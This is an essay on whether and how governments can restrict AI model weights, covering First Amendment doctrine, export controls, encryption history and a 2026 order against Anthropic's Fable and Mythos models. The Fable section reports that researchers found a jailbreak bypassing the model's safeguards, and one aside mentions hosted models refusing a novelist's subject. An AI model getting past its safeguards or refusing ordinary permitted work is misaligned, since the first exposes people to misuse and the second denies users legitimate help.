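Readers and listeners have First Amendment rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the same principle applies to AI outputs, since Americans may encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever the source. Salib, a leading sceptic, argues in a law review article that a model's answers are nobody's protected speech. But he accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers, so his view leaves room for a challenge by users.

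Such a challenge could matter a lot for Chinese models. An American who wants to download Kimi K3 has First Amendment rights, even though a Chinese company operating abroad does not. The government would no doubt cite the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the app's sale or closure. The Court relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' data through the app. That reasoning applies poorly to a downloaded model, which sends nothing back to its developer.

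Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because it consists of object code, and that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That is true of most people, but not of those most likely to sue, such as a journalist who doesn't want a company to log her questions or a novelist whose subject every hosted model refuses to discuss. A court would have to decide whether a hosted service gives these users a good enough substitute.

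### How SB 1047 might have fared

Critics argued that SB 1047 violated the First Amendment by obstructing the distribution of weights and by restricting what models may say. Salib and colleagues, three law professors who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, all thought both objections weak. They were writing about the text before the June amendments, and they admitted that it would have prevented some open releases. But it would have done so because of what a model could do, not because of anything its weights expressed, so they expected courts to apply a lenient test such as intermediate scrutiny and uphold it.

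They compared the bill to a burn ban in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They thought a court would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government, and that the bill itself might fail in court if regulators rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

The burn ban is a good comparison for some of the harms in the bill. A model that breaks into a power company's computers does the damage directly, much as Corley's program unlocked DVDs. But when a model gives a novice instructions for growing a pathogen, the harm depends on the novice reading and acting on them. The Second Circuit has denied protection to software that works "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient," which doesn't describe a tutorial. The argument from function is therefore stronger for hacking than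 for biology.

A state could still defend a rule about biology. Paradis himself accepts that a law could stop AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs, and courts have let governments punish people for spreading some instructions for committing crimes. But the state would then have to justify restricting speech, which is harder than showing that the rule doesn't restrict speech at all.

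### The hydrogen bomb article

The United States has a precedent for suppressing technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, "restricted data" covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. The unnamed official in Andreessen's White House story presumably had this law in mind. But the Act didn't make whole areas of physics disappear, and universities kept teaching nuclear physics.

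The rule had its one real test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication. He thought the article met the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which required that publication threaten direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In that case, the Supreme Court had found that the government hadn't justified stopping newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

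In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. An article is far more obviously speech than a file of weights, so the case suggests that a model would not be safe from restriction just because a court called it speech. But the case is a weak precedent. The trial judge's order was only preliminary, and no appeals court ruled on it because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Nobody in 1979 doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a judge asked to block a model would usually have to rely on a forecast, and the harm would usually occur only if someone else chose to misuse the model. The Atomic Energy Act, which the government used in the case, also covers only nuclear matters, so Congress would have to write a new law for AI.

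The government has less to prove under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring proof that any particular attack was coming. Salib and colleagues list speech that materially assists foreign terrorists among the kinds the Court has let governments restrict. But *Holder* is hard to apply to published weights because it concerned help given to, or coordinated with, named groups, and the Court did not extend its ruling to independent advocacy. A developer who posts weights for the whole world isn't coordinating with anyone.

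### Licensing with safeguards

The speech claim became prominent again in 2026. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that some people, including Preston Byrne, now want courts to treat AI models as speech. Mowshowitz replies that code is technically speech, but so are many things that governments regulate. Thorlin (2026), however, argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

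*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a paper supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at licensing and at secrecy rules for AI research. It concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection but doesn't rule out regulation. The institute calls the paper a starting point, since constitutional law is outside its expertise.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) still considered it unclear, as of October 2026, whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because the protections would add some time and paperwork but may keep a court from striking down the law if weights turn out to be speech.

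Courts developed procedural protections for speakers when American states still censored films. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and later cases, a censor must decide quickly and justify any refusal, and a court must be able to review that refusal promptly. The law must also set clear standards for refusing. An AI regulator following these rules would name in advance the capabilities that justify refusing a release, decide within weeks, and then prove its case to a judge. SB 1047 left the first judgement to the developer and so needed no censor, but a licensing law would need a clearer standard than "unreasonable risk." The regulator could also struggle to prove its case, because the best evidence that a model can help make a weapon may be too dangerous to put in a court file.

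### Right-to-compute laws

State legislatures can also protect weights, even if no court has ruled that they are speech. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is roughly the strict scrutiny standard. Its definition of those resources includes software and machine learning. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, offers a similar model bill to other states.

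Montana's law, like others of its kind, is weaker than it sounds. It protects owning and using computational resources, but deals less with publishing them. It also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls, so its sponsors evidently thought computing could be regulated. A later legislature could repeal the law or add an exception by ordinary vote. Because federal law overrides state law, Montana's law would give a developer there no defence against a federal export control on weights.

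## Whether restrictions on weights can be enforced

A restriction on weights can survive every court challenge and still fail to keep anyone from getting them. Weights are easy to copy. The 605-gigabyte version of Large 4 takes about 80 minutes to download over a gigabit connection, and nobody can recall the copies. A country that restricts its own developers also can't restrict those abroad, who may publish a comparable model anyway.

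The security researcher Peter Girnus made this argument in June 2026, after the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes him saying that the encryption controls of the 1990s "collapsed because math does not stop at customs." Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, makes the broader point that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Girnus is right about how the encryption controls ended, but they had a large effect before that.

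### What the encryption controls delayed

The US government mainly limited the length of the encryption keys in exported products. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export products only if the keys were about 40 bits long, which allows 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, possible keys. The American edition of the Netscape browser used 128 bits, which allows 2^88 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours on about 250 workstations.

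Export controls did not stop the spread of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann wrote and released in 1991. Someone posted it online, and it soon reached other countries. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version as a set of books, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies were also selling encryption. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

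In January 2000 the government gave up most of the policy. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government.

But few people used PGP. Most relied on the encryption in their browser, and outside North America that was usually the weak version. The controls therefore kept strong encryption from most ordinary users for most of a decade, although anyone determined to get it could. The weak keys also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make about a third of encrypted websites use them. Corgea, a security company, complains that such rules bind only the people "who least need to be stopped." That is a fair criticism of the encryption controls, but it implies that they did bind many people.

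Printing would not help anyone export a large model. At 3,000 weights to a page, Large 4 would fill about 350 million pages. Printing would also be unnecessary once the file was online.

### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that largely avoided the problem of copying because it covered the weights of closed models. The rule applied to those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, under a new classification called 4E091. Sending such weights abroad would generally have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

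The rule excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the restrictions would have loosened as open models improved. US export rules generally don't cover published information anyway, and a licence serves little purpose for a file anyone can download.

This made the rule easier to enforce, because it applied to secret files on guarded servers. It also created an odd gap, since a developer that couldn't send its weights privately to a company in Beijing could still post them for everyone in Beijing to download. The gap mattered less in early 2025 than it might seem, because the largest version of Llama 3.1, then among the biggest open-weight models, had taken only about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

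In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the rule was never tested in practice.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The same administration later used export controls far more aggressively. In June 2026 Anthropic was offering Mythos 5, a model good at finding security flaws in software, to vetted organizations. The public could use Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a set of prompts that bypassed the safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government.

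On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. According to ChinaTalk, this came as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

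David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, defended the order. He wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails" and that if the guardrails failed, the wrong people would have Mythos (*Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

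The order shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in an evening. The government could do this because one company, subject to American law, held the weights. If Anthropic had published them in May, the same order could have stopped Anthropic's own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept running.

Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. An order against a hosted model may therefore delay access to its capabilities by a few months. It may also drive customers away. An article in Lawfare reports that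 the Japanese lab Sakana began advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

### How the investors responded

Masnick (2026) accused investors of hypocrisy in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. He said people who had attacked Biden's much milder order were now defending Trump's or keeping quiet. Two weeks later he wrote in Techdirt that there had been only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz.

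The charge fits Sacks, a venture capitalist who endorsed Andreessen's story about the Biden White House and also defended this order. It fits Andreessen less well. Alongside news of the order, Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported a post in which he joked that AI regulators in an earlier age would have banned horse-drawn carriages. So he wasn't entirely silent about regulation, though the joke was much milder than his 2023 warning of a new totalitarianism.

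Others in the industry did object. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In any case, an investor's inconsistency does not affect whether governments can control weights.

### Chips, hosts and customers

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages that a model's makers or users can't easily avoid and that a government can watch.

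Training is the most obvious one. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in a large training run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 7,900 chip-years

To finish training in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $870 million. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Very few companies can make such chips, so a government has a reasonable chance of finding out who bought them.

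Hosting is also fairly visible. A hobbyist can run a compressed model at home, but serving millions of people takes a data centre, which is run by an identifiable company with a bank account. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work, but it too favours acting through the companies that provide access to models.

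Business use is even easier to find, because companies often announce it. Techdirt reports that a founder of the delivery company DoorDash said publicly that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper for the company's purposes. DoorDash would presumably stop using the model if the law required it to.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. That depends heavily on whom the ban covers. A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights, or forbid companies to host or use certain models, and both rules would apply to identifiable businesses. A ban on possession would be far harder to enforce, since the police would have to search people's hard drives.

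They also raise the question of digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A foreign government that saw Washington switch off a hosted model overnight with the June order has good reason to want weights on its own servers, and so to refuse to join an American ban.

### Ways round the chokepoints

A compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 7,900 chip-years to train would take about 98. A developer could train it in a year with 98 chips, which no government could expect to notice. The threshold would still cover the largest training runs, but developers could reach the older level of ability without crossing it.

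Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says evidence suggests that American hardware controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies, yet DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models.

Developers can also save computing through distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong hosted model and training their own model on its answers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says this lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3.

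Techdirt doubted that Fable 5 could have been the source, because it had been available so briefly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) dates Moonshot's announcement of K3 to 16 July, when the public had had about three weeks of access to Fable in total. Earlier Claude models remain a possible source. A company can watch for distillation because the questions pass through its own service, but someone who spreads them across thousands of accounts is hard to spot.

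Smuggling directly weakens the control on chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year and a half. One network of this size would not put a country at the frontier of AI development, but several might bring it significantly closer.

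Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticizes the Commerce Department for failing to enforce the rules against smuggling and for allowing powerful chips to go to China legally. If chips reach China because the government chose not to stop them, that is poor evidence that chokepoints can't work.

Developers outside the United States keep releasing weights, and an American rule would not directly bind them. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of K3 on 27 July and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable models published by other Chinese companies.

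### The July 2026 dispute over a ban

K3 prompted a public fight over whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Listing them would effectively have required American companies to get a licence before using the labs' models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation.

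Nvidia organized an open letter against restrictions, and much of the industry signed it. OpenAI and Google signed some days later, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

In the passages of the letter that Techdirt quotes, the signatories argue that open weights increase competition and lower costs, and that customers can adapt such models and keep control of their data. On safety, they say that outsiders can find and fix problems in open models, while closed ones can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is an argument about what to regulate and when. They don't rely on the slogan in these passages, or argue that weights are mathematics, that publishing them is protected speech, or that a ban would be impossible to enforce.

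These arguments are better than the slogan because evidence can count for or against them. The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and several other signatories competed with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter about competition and customer control. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

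He also gave a practical reason against banning American businesses from using Chinese models: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Anthropic was one of those companies, so on this point he was arguing against its commercial interest.

Techdirt thought the rest of his position self-serving, and asked why he would also act against distillation if tests catch dangerous models however their developers made them. One reason is that the United States can require tests before an American company releases a model, but it can't make Moonshot wait for the results before posting weights from Beijing. Limits on chips and distillation affect what Moonshot can build in the first place. Techdirt is still right that these limits would also hold back cheaper competitors whose models are harmless.

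An article in Tech Policy Press took a position between the two camps. It opposed any ban on open models but said the duties to reduce risk that apply to closed models should apply to open ones too.

### Stopping every copy and reducing use

People who say that a restriction "can't work" often mean that it can't stop every copy. That is true of published weights, but many laws are useful even though they don't stop every violation. If American hosts and app stores dropped a model that makes sexual images of real people, a determined user could still find it, but far fewer people would use it casually and there would be fewer victims. Similarly, a government that wants its businesses to depend less on Chinese models only needs most of them to comply, and most probably would.

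Reducing use helps much less where a single copy of a model could do enormous damage, for instance by helping a group make a biological weapon. A restriction before release would reduce that danger only if it covered every developer able to build such a model.

Restrictions that only delay attackers' access to a capability can still help. Early in 2026, Anthropic let selected organizations use a version of Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. ProPublica reported that in April alone the model found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft product that many governments use. A Microsoft manager told engineers to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up. By mid-May, Microsoft had yet to patch most of the serious flaws Mythos had found in its popular products, so a few more months would have been valuable.

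How long a delay lasts now depends a good deal on China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. If Beijing then blocked the release of the most dangerous ones, the argument that other countries will publish anyway would be much weaker, though developers such as Mistral could still publish.
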